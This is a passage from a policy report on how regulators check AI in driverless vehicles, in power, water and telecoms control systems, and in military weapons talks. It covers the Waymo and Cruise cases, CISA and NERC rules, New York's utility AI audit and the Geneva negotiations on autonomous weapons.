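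Traditional vehicle standards cover things an engineer can measure, such as stopping distance, but not whether software brakes at the right moment. When NHTSA proposed in June 2026 to let driverless cars do without brake pedals, it called the software's timing "an independent question", according to *Federal vehicle safety at midyear* (2026), a review of American policy by the law firm Covington.

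Road tests alone cannot show whether the company's lorries kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles that Americans drive. A fleet with that death rate would have a 5 per cent chance of driving 300 million miles without a death, since e^−3 is about 0.05. The company would therefore need about 300 million miles without a death to be 95 per cent confident that its lorries have a lower death rate. With 100 lorries each covering 200,000 miles a year, this would take 15 years, and its engineers would have changed the software many times by then.

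Less serious crashes are more common, so they provide evidence sooner. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation by Britain's Department for Transport, cites research by Waymo, the American robotaxi company owned by Alphabet. The research found that over 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel, Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. These figures are Waymo's own and cover taxis rather than heavy lorries.

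Regulators therefore increasingly ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For the lorry, the main claim might be that it poses no unreasonable risk on the listed motorways. A supporting claim might be that it stops before entering a closed lane. The argument could be that its sensors recognise traffic cones from 200 metres and that it can stop within 120 metres. The evidence might include track tests, thousands of simulated roadworks and records of drives with a safety driver on board. A reviewer can challenge any part of the case, for example by asking whether the simulations included cones that had blown over on a wet night.

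The maker writes the safety case and chooses the evidence, so a regulator also needs to know how the maker works. Auditors examine its safety management system, the procedures it uses to find hazards, decide whether a new version is ready and respond to problems on the road. Once the lorry is in service, an onboard recorder stores data about its driving, the maker reports crashes, and the regulator can investigate and demand a recall.

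### Three systems in late 2026

The UN rules, the United States and Britain put these stages together differently.

| | UN rules | United States | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the vehicle is on the road | A national authority approves the design | The maker certifies it, with no federal test of how well the software drives | Type approval, then authorisation to drive itself |
| Main evidence | Safety case, audit of the maker, checks on its test methods | Crash reports, complaints and investigations | Assessment against published safety principles, on top of type approval |
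| Afterwards | The maker monitors and reports, and the vehicle stores data | Recalls and fines | Demands for information, searches, suspension |
| Position in early December 2026 | Regulation not yet in force | Current reporting order in force since June 2025 | Authorisation scheme not yet in force |

A United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the UN rules on 24 June 2026 under two agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise one another's type approvals. Under the 1998 agreement, which includes the United States and China, each country decides how to put the rules into its own law. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified governments that the regulation under the 1958 agreement will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It therefore cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

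These rules cover goods vehicles as well as cars and buses. They rely more on the safety case, the safety management system and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to meeting records in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects documents on vehicle rules. The driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that vehicles must record safety-relevant data and keep it available for oversight.

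The United States supported the UN rules, but they don't bind American makers until NHTSA writes them into its own rules. In June NHTSA withdrew a proposed voluntary federal programme for automated vehicles. Covington reports that companies had indicated few would join and that safety groups had called a voluntary scheme too weak. Some states, including California, require permits. The main federal source of information is mandatory crash reporting.

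NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) names the companies that must report crashes, including the lorry developers Aurora and Kodiak. They must report a crash within five days if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, set off an air bag, or left a vehicle needing a tow. Most lesser crashes go into a monthly report. The 30-second rule prevents a company from leaving out a crash because its software gave up control just before impact. Companies must report even unconfirmed allegations, including ones they learn of from the news. The maximum fine is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

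American law can be an obstacle to driverless lorries for reasons unrelated to how well they drive. A federal rule relies on the driver of a stopped lorry to get out and place warning signals on the road. Covington explains that Aurora sued after being refused an exemption, then obtained a temporary waiver in January 2026 that other operators can also use. In May, a House committee approved a bill that would set federal safety requirements for driverless lorries and make their operators report incidents.

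Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives the transport secretary the power to authorise automated vehicles and strong powers to act afterwards. To authorise a vehicle, the transport secretary must be satisfied that it can drive itself "safely and legally" in specified places and conditions. A named company is then responsible for keeping it up to that standard. The transport secretary can suspend the authorisation while investigating a suspected problem, and can withdraw it after a single traffic offence by the vehicle.

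Most of this scheme is not yet in force. Permits for automated passenger services have been available since 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). But the law firm CMS, in *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, does not expect the full scheme, including authorisation, until the second half of 2027.

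### Software updates and the model itself

Approval would mean little if the maker could then change the software without another assessment. A UN working paper on AI in vehicles, also collected by GlobalAutoRegs, explains that driving systems covered by vehicle safety rules don't keep learning on the road. Retraining the model creates a new version, which engineers must test and have assessed again before releasing it under UN Regulation 156.

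Regulation 156 sets rules for software updates. The maker must keep a register of the approved software before and after each update, with hashes or similar data. Each vehicle holds an identification number for this software, which an inspector can read by plugging in a standard device. If an update affects anything the authority approved, the maker must go back to the authority. A dishonest maker could program the vehicle to report a false number, as an army could with a drone. But a vehicle maker would risk its approval in every country that recognises it, and its own engineers could expose it.

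In the United States, a company can release new driving software without approval from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). If the update fixes a safety defect, the company must also file a recall, which in this case is a formal notice of the defect and its remedy. The company can install the update remotely, and may do so before NHTSA receives the notice. NHTSA can then investigate whether the fix worked.

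*Shaping the future of automated vehicles*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, reports that Britain plans to adopt Regulation 156 and a UN regulation on cyber security. Britain has not yet decided when an update would require a new authorisation. Some respondents to a government consultation wanted the safety principles to cover updates, but the Department for Transport prefers to deal with many such matters elsewhere in the scheme.

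None of the three systems depends on a regulator understanding the neural network. Under the UN rules, the authority sees the maker's claims, its test methods and results, and how it manages safety. NHTSA may see nothing about a model until something goes wrong, and crash reports then show how the vehicle behaved. The public learns less, because companies can ask to keep secret the software version and whether the vehicle was operating in conditions it was designed for. British officials will be able to demand documents, question staff and search premises under a warrant, so they could probably obtain the model, but they would still learn more from watching the vehicle drive.

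### School buses and closed lanes

NHTSA is now investigating whether one of Waymo's software fixes worked. Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, but some Waymo cars drove past. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped and then set off while a pupil was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more. Waymo said it had updated all affected cars by mid-November 2025, and the following month it announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*).

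In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the reported incidents had happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The update clearly did not end the problem, but it may have reduced violations per encounter with a stopped bus, which is the number that matters. Almost a year had passed since the update, so there had been more time for incidents.

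The crash-reporting order would not have revealed these violations, because passing a bus without hitting anyone is not a crash. The schools provided the evidence, but NHTSA still did not formally question the remedy until the next school year.

California acted faster that month on a different fault. Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November. Nobody was hurt. The state barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. Waymo also filed two recalls, one for cars entering closed lanes and the other for cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Rivers reports that each recall covered 4,488 vehicles,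 but The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report that put the number at 3,871.

Waymo had already updated its software to deal with the police signals. It had no lasting fix for the closed lanes, so it kept its cars off freeways in the meantime. Anyone beside the road can check whether Waymo is following that restriction, but testing whether new software recognises closed lanes takes many encounters with roadworks.

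In October, the European Commission proposed that the next version of the UN rules require makers to have an emergency recovery plan for faults that affect a whole fleet, according to documents collected by GlobalAutoRegs.

### What Cruise left out

These checks depend heavily on what companies tell regulators. In 2023 Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors, left out of its account of a crash that its car had dragged a pedestrian. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

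The next day, Cruise staff met city, state and federal officials and played a video of the crash. They did not mention the dragging, although many people at the company already knew about it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned what happened next from another government agency. Cruise insisted it had played the whole recording. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that the staff had meant to let the video "speak for itself", and that a bad internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing all of it. Cruise's written crash reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

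California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. In 2024, it agreed to pay $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. These penalties came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company in which General Motors had invested billions. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more, because without them it had no driverless taxi business in its home city. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi work in December 2024.

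Cruise had good footage of the crash, so better recorders would not have solved this problem. The officials needed their own copy of the full recording and time to watch it. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* will address the dishonesty more directly by making it a crime for a company to give the government false or misleading information relevant to safety, or to withhold such information when it has a duty to provide it. The Act has a more serious offence for some cases where somebody dies or is seriously injured, and senior managers can also be liable.

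### Barring a supplier instead of inspecting its software

A vehicle may drive safely and still be a security risk if its supplier answers to a rival government. The supplier could use the vehicle's cameras to spy, or send an update that stops thousands of cars at once. The US Commerce Department addressed this in January 2025 with a rule on connected vehicles, which communicate with outside networks. Starting with model year 2027, the rule bans software for automated driving and outside communications from companies under the ownership, control or direction of China or Russia. A ban on communications hardware follows in model year 2030.

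The rule requires makers and importers to know who supplied the software and to file declarations that they comply. It does not require inspectors to find out whether the software contains anything harmful. Software that existed before 17 March 2026 is exempt unless a Chinese or Russian company continues to maintain it.

The rule is much easier to enforce than inspecting software would be, because the department can examine contracts and company ownership without understanding any code. But it excludes safe products along with dangerous ones, and it offers no protection if someone hacks a supplier in a friendly country. It also leaves out the driverless lorry, because it applies only to passenger vehicles of up to about 4.5 tonnes. The department said at the time that it would deal with lorries and buses separately.

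In June 2026, China and the United States both supported the UN rules on automated driving. They could agree on how to judge whether a vehicle drives safely because both want fewer crashes. That agreement doesn't give the US government a reason to trust a Chinese company's next update. Britain's Act lets officials share information about a company with foreign regulators who do similar work, but this helps only where both governments want to find the same faults.

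### Aircraft and trains

Aviation and rail regulators also combine approval, audits and investigations, but they demand more certainty before service begins. Engineers who write critical aircraft software normally have to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. This works poorly for a neural network, whose parameters don't correspond to individual requirements. Many driverless metro trains run on conventional software and closed tracks, so they don't need a model that recognises cyclists. Both fields have also had dishonest manufacturers. In aviation, Boeing employees misled the American regulator about flight-control software on the 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people.

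### Which conditions do the work

Companies cooperate because regulators have legal powers and because they want to stay in the market. A maker lets auditors in because it cannot sell the vehicle otherwise, and it reports crashes partly because it fears losing its permits. Judging by Cruise's penalties, fines alone would be a weak substitute. Regulators also need to know whom to hold responsible. NHTSA can serve its reporting order on Aurora but would struggle to serve one on thousands of people who had each downloaded driving software and installed it in a van.

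Public roads provide evidence that the maker does not control. Austin's schools could see that Waymo's cars were passing their buses without having access to the company's software. If the same cars had operated inside a military base, the regulator would have depended much more on the company's own account.

These conditions work best for finding faults that recur and are small enough for people to learn from. A fleet that misreads roadworks will usually do so many times, giving engineers and officials repeated chances to notice. The conditions work much less well for finding a hidden function that somebody means to use only once. A Chinese carmaker that wanted to sell in the United States would have a known address, a legal duty to report crashes and a strong commercial reason to behave well. The Commerce Department still banned such companies' software, because years of safe driving would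 not show what the cars might do after an update sent during a war.

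## How AI in critical infrastructure is checked

Nobody outside an electricity control room can watch its software at work, whereas schools in Austin could see Waymo's cars pass their buses. The public learns of a software mistake only if it causes a power cut, so regulators depend heavily on what the operator records and reports.

AI in power, water and telecommunications often runs on or beside operational technology, the computers and networks that control physical equipment such as breakers, pumps and valves. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, sorts these systems into levels and gives typical uses of AI at each.

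| Level | Equipment | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, and the devices that move or switch things | Supplies data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small models detect faults, balance load or keep the plant in a safe state |
| 2 | Control screens and supervision of one process | Models look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Models predict maintenance needs and recommend actions to operators |
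| 4 and 5 | Office networks | Language models and agents analyse exported data and help to run the business |

Levels 0 to 3 mostly use small predictive models that fall far below any compute threshold. Large language models usually run only on office systems, and the agencies write that these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" about physical equipment.

The AI uses that electricity companies describe in public are mostly forecasting, inspection and maintenance. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that New York's utilities use AI to predict outages and demand, and that the state's power authority has used it to analyse drone pictures of trees near its lines. Tools for control rooms are being developed. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, says machine learning can give operators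 recommendations in real time. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding tools for the same purpose.

Water companies use models to schedule pumps and recommend chemical doses. Telecoms companies give software more direct control, though over smaller decisions. For example, software in a mobile network may put some transmitters into sleep mode at night and reactivate them in the morning without human approval.

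### From advice to control

Even a forecast can control equipment if software acts on it. In many regions, software uses the demand forecast to decide which power stations should run and sends them instructions every few minutes. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation for one of the bodies that enforce American grid standards, Dziho (2026) trained a simple model to predict demand in Texas. Its average error was 480 megawatts on a system that peaks at 70,000 to 85,000. That is under 1 per cent of the peak, but about the output of a power station. If dispatch software used this forecast, the error would change what power stations did without an engineer's approval.

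At first, the switching software in the control room has less direct control over the breakers, because an engineer has to confirm each step. Suppose it makes 200 recommendations a day and 1 per cent are wrong. In the first month, the engineers check each one against the network diagram and catch nine out of ten mistakes, so one bad step gets through every five days. After a year of mostly good advice, they glance at the screen and press "confirm". If they now catch only one mistake in ten, nine bad steps get through every five days, even though the software is just as accurate and an engineer must still approve each step.

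The log would show some of this. For example, the time between recommendation and approval might have fallen from 90 seconds to four. But a high acceptance rate alone proves little, because engineers should accept most of the advice from a good tool.

Reliance on warnings is harder to detect. Another of Dziho's demonstrations used a model to find points on a small network where the voltage was under stress. In the test, it flagged 16 of the 21 stressed points and wrongly flagged two of the 24 normal ones. Engineers who trusted it would stop looking at the 27 points it had not flagged, five of which were stressed. The log would contain no hasty approvals, because the engineers had nothing to approve. The European Commission's draft guidelines nevertheless leave some warning software of this kind outside the high-risk class.

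A changed setting can let the software act without an engineer's approval. The switching software might have an option to carry out a step if nobody objects within 60 seconds, and a manager might turn it on during a storm and forget to turn it off. The same breakers would open and close as before, so only an inspector who checked the settings while the option was on would notice.

### What supervisors already examine

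Infrastructure companies face much more supervision than most users of AI, but almost all of it predates the technology. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada. Under its rules and similar ones elsewhere, operators undergo four main kinds of checks.

Licensing tests the people who operate infrastructure. Staff who control the high-voltage grid, for example, must hold a NERC certificate, which shows that they know the reliability rules and emergency procedures but not that they can tell when an AI model is wrong.

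Cyber security audits check who can log in, how the company protects remote connections and whether it installs security patches. These checks are about keeping intruders out, so a model that gives bad advice could pass them all. One NERC standard, CIP-010, comes close to requiring an inventory, because companies must record the operating system, applications and custom software on their more important control systems and authorise changes to them. An AI program would appear in this record under its product name and version, but nothing would mark it as AI.

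Incident reports describe what went wrong, usually after a serious disruption. The EU's NIS2 directive covers essential operators in sectors such as energy, water and telecommunications. These companies must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours of learning of it, and normally a final report within a month of that notice.

Engineering standards limit physical results, such as how much current a line may carry. They apply whether a person, an ordinary program or a neural network made the decision, so they are useful for undeclared AI, although they don't reveal that it is there.

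None of these checks requires a company to tell its regulator where it uses AI, but New York now does. Walton's *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (2026) reports that the state's regulators launched an audit of gas, water and electricity companies on 17 September 2026. Companies had 60 days to file a complete inventory of their AI uses and disclose their policies, according to Utility Dive. They must also file further reports twice a year that identify the kind of model they use, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026).

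| Rule or guidance | Is it binding? | Must the operator declare its AI? |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's guidance | No | No, but it advises operators to keep an inventory for themselves |
| NERC standards | Yes, for the high-voltage grid | No, though software on important systems must be on record |
| NIS2 directive | Yes, through national laws | No, though supervisors can demand information |
| EU AI Act | Yes, but duties for infrastructure start in December 2027 | Partly: the system's provider must register it nationally if it is high-risk |
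| New York's order | Yes, for the state's electricity, gas and water companies | Yes, every use |

New York borrowed a broad definition of AI that is almost the same as CISA's. It covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. The inventory should therefore include forecasts as well as automatic switching, without the difficult line that the European Commission tried to draw between them. The inventory would be most useful if each entry also listed what the system can command. The regulators plan to judge the companies' procedures against commonly accepted frameworks for AI governance. They may find few that fit, since current international standards for AI are, according to CISA, mostly written for office computing.

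Other regulators have done less. The Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson Opens Formal Inquiry* (2026) announces an inquiry into AI at energy and water companies, but its title is about using AI to deliver energy and water "more efficiently and reliably". Texas RE, the regional body for which Dziho works, rates AI a moderate risk, partly because data centres use so much electricity. Dziho advises companies to fit AI into the existing NERC standards. Yet AI was not among the six risks that Texas RE (2026) listed as guiding this year's compliance work. The list did include supply chains and remote connections, so auditors may still come across AI while examining those.

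NERC's standards also exclude most local distribution, generally lines below 100 kilovolts. A state regulator such as New York's may therefore be the main overseer of a control room that switches power between streets.

### Failures and near misses

No public inquiry seems to have blamed an AI model for a serious failure of power, water or telecommunications. The best-documented cases involve ordinary software, but AI could fail people in the same ways.

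On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had stopped working that afternoon, and its operators did not realise this for more than an hour. The regional coordinator had a program that estimated the state of the grid every few minutes, but an analyst had turned off its automatic runs to deal with a fault and forgotten to turn them back on.

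A telecoms failure shows how an advisory score can weaken human checks. In July 2022, a faulty configuration change cut off more than 12 million customers of the Canadian company Rogers for about a day. Xona Partners, consultants to Canada's telecoms regulator, found that Rogers had first rated the seven-stage project as high-risk. After the early stages went well, the company's risk-scoring algorithm reduced the rating to low for the stage that caused the outage. The algorithm only rated the risk, but its low score meant that people examined the change less closely.

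Sometimes nobody can establish what caused an incident. In February 2021, someone raised the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical, from 100 to 11,100 parts per million at a water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida. An operator saw the change and reversed it before it could harm anyone. The local sheriff blamed a hacker, but the former city manager later said that an employee had probably made a mistake.

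The cause of a failure could be even harder to find when AI is involved. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said that most utilities could not work out afterwards what information an AI system had used, what it had done with it, or why. A company that cannot do this cannot report an AI failure accurately, even if it wants to.

Incident reports may also fail to show that AI contributed to a failure. American electricity companies report major disturbances to the Department of Energy on a form whose listed causes include weather, equipment failure and operator action. If an engineer followed bad advice from AI switching software, the company could truthfully enter "operator action". Companies seldom have to report near misses, and regulators keep many incident reports confidential because the reports describe weaknesses in the network.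 The lack of known AI failures is therefore weak evidence that there have been none. It is stronger evidence that AI has not caused a blackout on the scale of the one in 2003, because a blackout that large would probably have led to a public investigation.

Following CISA's guidance would make investigations easier. It advises companies to log each AI system's inputs and outputs with the time they occurred, and to give the AI its own identity in the log so that nobody mistakes its actions for an engineer's. Daily hashes sent to the regulator would protect this log too.

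### AI that the operator does not know it has

An inventory can include only the AI systems the company knows about. Suppose the maker of a controller adds a small fault-detection model to a software update that also closes a security hole. The grid company's engineers install the update for the security fix and record the change from version 4.1 to version 4.2. Nobody deliberately bought an AI system, so an honest manager may leave the model out of the report to New York.

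CISA notes that some industrial devices already come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to work. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor can replace it without changing anything at the plant. The plant's software record would then stay the same even though the advice on its screens had changed.

The guidance tells companies to use their contracts to require vendors to give details of AI features and to warn them if the vendor finds that its AI can give improper advice. It also tells companies to ask for the ability to turn the AI off and to run the product without a constant connection to the vendor. A large grid company might get all this, but a small-town water utility that buys three controllers has little bargaining power with a global manufacturer.

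A software bill of materials, which lists the components in a program, would help somewhat. It might show that a controller contains a library for running neural networks, which would prompt the company to ask what the library is for. But the list might not identify which model the library runs or whether that model can move a valve. CISA says the minimum contents of the list are the same for AI as for other software, although the G7 countries have discussed adding more.

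From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, will require makers of most digital products to list at least the main software components in each product. Makers do not have to publish these lists, but authorities can ask to see them.

A regulator can also compare different companies' declarations. If seven utilities use the same controller and only three declare its fault-detection model, the other four probably don't know about it. The regulator can therefore compile a more complete inventory than any one company could. A rival state can't make this comparison because it doesn't have the declarations.

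### Limits, fallback and drills

If nobody can be sure of finding all the AI, it makes sense to limit what any software can do to the plant. Power grids already have protective relays, which open a breaker within a fraction of a second when they detect a fault, without instructions from the control room. A water works can similarly fit a dosing pump that physically cannot deliver a dangerous amount, whatever command the software sends.

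When AI controls equipment, a simple program can check each command before it takes effect. Google has let an AI system control the cooling in some of its data centres since 2018 and reported average energy savings of about 30 per cent. The local control system checks the AI's instructions against limits set by the operators, who can take over at any time. A grid company could block any command to open more than one breaker a minute, or to energise a line where a crew is working. A command within such limits can still be unsafe. For example, opening a breaker that would be harmless on a cool morning may start an outage on a hot afternoon.

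The strictest limit is a link that carries data in only one direction. The plant sends readings to the AI through an optical fibre with a transmitter at the plant's end and a receiver at the AI's end, so the AI cannot send anything back. CISA prefers designs that push data out of the plant like this. An engineer has to read the AI's advice on a separate screen and enter any command by hand, so changing a setting in the AI cannot give it control of the plant.

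Fallback means being able to continue without the AI. CISA advises companies to set a threshold for how poorly the AI can perform before they return to ordinary automation or manual control. Ordinary automation is often more realistic, since engineers might operate a few dozen breakers by hand but not thousands of batteries and solar farms. The fallback also must not depend on the system that has failed. During the Rogers outage, staff struggled to make repairs partly because they relied on the company's own network to reach its equipment and one another.

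Companies need drills to know whether a fallback works, especially since staff who rely on AI may lose their manual skills, as CISA warns. NERC already makes the main grid operators test the loss of a control room every year and run their backup arrangements for at least two hours. But if the backup site uses the same AI, this drill does not test whether staff can work without it. A company could turn off the AI's switching advice for a whole shift on a quiet day and record which tasks took longer.

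A regulator could also test whether engineers still check the software's advice. On a training simulator, the software would recommend 100 steps, ten of them deliberately wrong. Engineers who caught only one of the ten would be approving whatever appeared rather than making real decisions. This test would give much better evidence of human control than a log of button presses, though people may be more careful when they know they are in a simulator.

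Outsiders cannot check all these measures equally safely. As with weapons, proof of compliance may tell an attacker what to target.

| Measure | How an outsider could check it | What the check could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Component list | Compare it with the installed equipment and the vendors' lists | Products and versions, and so which known flaws an attacker could use |
| Limits on commands | Send test commands to a spare controller | Little for general limits, but a great deal for limits specific to the network |
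| One-way link | Trace the cables and examine the device | The location and type of the equipment |
| Drill without AI | Watch it, or receive only the result | Emergency procedures, or only whether staff coped |
| Test with wrong advice | Receive the number of mistakes that staff caught | Little, if the test uses an imaginary network |

Utilities could show outsiders the general limits on the AI, such as a rule that it may open only one breaker at a time, because these reveal almost nothing about the grid. They could leave the specific limits to inspectors with security clearance, who would read them on site, because an attacker who saw a rule against ever opening breakers 12 and 31 together would know exactly which two to open.

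The one-way link and the test with wrong advice are the easiest to check safely, and they cover different problems. Inspectors can confirm that the AI has no route to the breakers that day, but somebody could add a cable later. Inspecting the link also cannot show whether the engineer who types in the commands has thought about them. The test with wrong advice, run in a simulator, checks this, but only if the company sends its ordinary shift instead of its best engineers. A domestic regulator can choose the shift itself and return without notice to look at the cables.

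## Rules that states accept without international verification

No international agreement gives anyone the right to inspect an army's AI the way a regulator can go back and reinspect a grid company's cables. Governments have still made several promises about military AI, but each state checks its own compliance.

### Two more years of talks in Geneva

The main talks on autonomous weapons have taken place since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that regulates particular kinds of weapons in separate protocols. At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, most members hoped to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. Instead, on 21 November, the members told a group of government experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

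According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the draft still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" at about two in the morning. Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were gone by half past three.

The experts will meet for ten days a year and report to the treaty's members in 2028, according to a Japanese account of the final document, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). They must also recommend whether states should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. This goes slightly further than their previous mandate, which required only "elements" of an instrument. The table compares the decision with the main proposals.

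| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| The Peruvian chair of the responsible committee | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument whose legal status is undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

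The United States argued in a working paper that states could update a non-binding document more easily than a treaty as technology changed, and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that autonomous functions in weapons can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia similarly argued at a preparatory meeting in September that the existing laws of war fully cover these weapons and that each state should decide for itself how humans control them (automatic transcript, United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*).

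*‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites two EU diplomats who told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, JURIST reports. Supporters argue that the laws of war were not written for machines that choose targets. In October, a committee of the UN General Assembly had voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to urge negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. But the Geneva convention works by consensus, so one objection can stop a treaty.

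In these arguments, the United States and Russia objected to new binding limits as such and did not rely on the difficulty of verification. A better way of checking drones would therefore probably not have changed the result.

### Which weapons the definition covers

The conference did endorse a definition, which the experts had adopted on 4 September. An earlier official draft, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), describes a system of weapons and other technology that can find, choose and attack a target without a human operator intervening. The September version keeps this idea but excludes cases where the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the time.

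Before the group adopted the definition, its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said that whether a system meets it depends on what the system "is capable of", not on its main function or intended purpose, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. By his reading, a weapon can fall outside the definition if people choose a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, but it is autonomous if they choose only a class of targets and the system picks individual ones within it.

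The definition settles some of the cases described earlier. A pilot who selects a lorry before jamming cuts the link has chosen the target, so a drone that then steers itself into the lorry would normally fall outside the definition. A drone programmed to attack any tank in an area falls within it. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia is harder to classify, because its operators chose a petrol station and its software apparently selected the propane tanks. If the station was the target, Russia could argue that people had chosen it.

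An outsider who finds the wreckage may be able to work out what the drone could do, but not what its operators had decided before launch. A definition based on capability would also be hard to verify. Gubrud and Altmann thought it virtually impossible to confirm that a weapon's software has no autonomous option.

### National checks and missing inspectors

The December 2025 draft does not provide for international verification. States would not have to admit inspectors, declare their weapons or report to a treaty body. They would conduct their own legal reviews and tests, and set up "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate incidents that may have broken the law. The draft also says states should review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies or attacks targets. This is a sensible response to the software update problem, but the army that writes the update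 would also review it.

Later changes to the draft removed some provisions that might have helped inspectors. Under the earlier text, states were not to manufacture, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that could not be used lawfully. In September, the chair removed a paragraph that, according to Austria, covered manufacturing. *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (United Nations, 2026) records the chair's explanation that some states rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing duties. A rule on manufacturing would at least have given inspectors a reason to visit factories, whereas a rule on use leaves them only the battlefield to inspect.

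Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final report dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. After an attack, investigators would need traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached a result. The scheme of hashed attack records depends on something similar. Turkey stated for the record that nothing in the report should be read as requiring states to share source code or training data.

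The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects nobody can predict, but the experts agreed on neither. Outsiders can observe what governments say in Geneva and whether they publish their policies, but the agreed elements do not require governments to show anyone their weapons.

### Declarations and summits

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023, covers much more than autonomous weapons. More than 50 states have endorsed it, though not China or Russia. It is not binding and has no inspectors. The declaration says states should review the legality of military AI, put senior officials in charge of its most consequential uses, test it throughout its life and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways.

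Governments that endorse the declaration agree to publish appropriate information about how they carry it out, so outsiders can easily check whether a defence ministry has a policy, but not whether the ministry follows it. For example, the Pentagon issued a public directive in January 2023 that requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the reviews themselves are not public.

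A separate series of international summits on responsible military AI has produced similar promises. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 attending countries endorsed the final declaration, and the United States and China were not among them. Outsiders can at least see from the signatures which countries were unwilling to make even a voluntary promise.

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a much narrower commitment in Peru in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment matters because it came from two nuclear rivals, and neither had to give up anything it was known to want. But they set out no way to verify it, and states' procedures for ordering a nuclear attack are closely guarded secrets. Even if a president has to give the order, the president may have six minutes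 to respond to a warning that AI produced. Outsiders can check only whether later leaders repeat the commitment and whether published doctrine contradicts it.

### Weapons reviews at home

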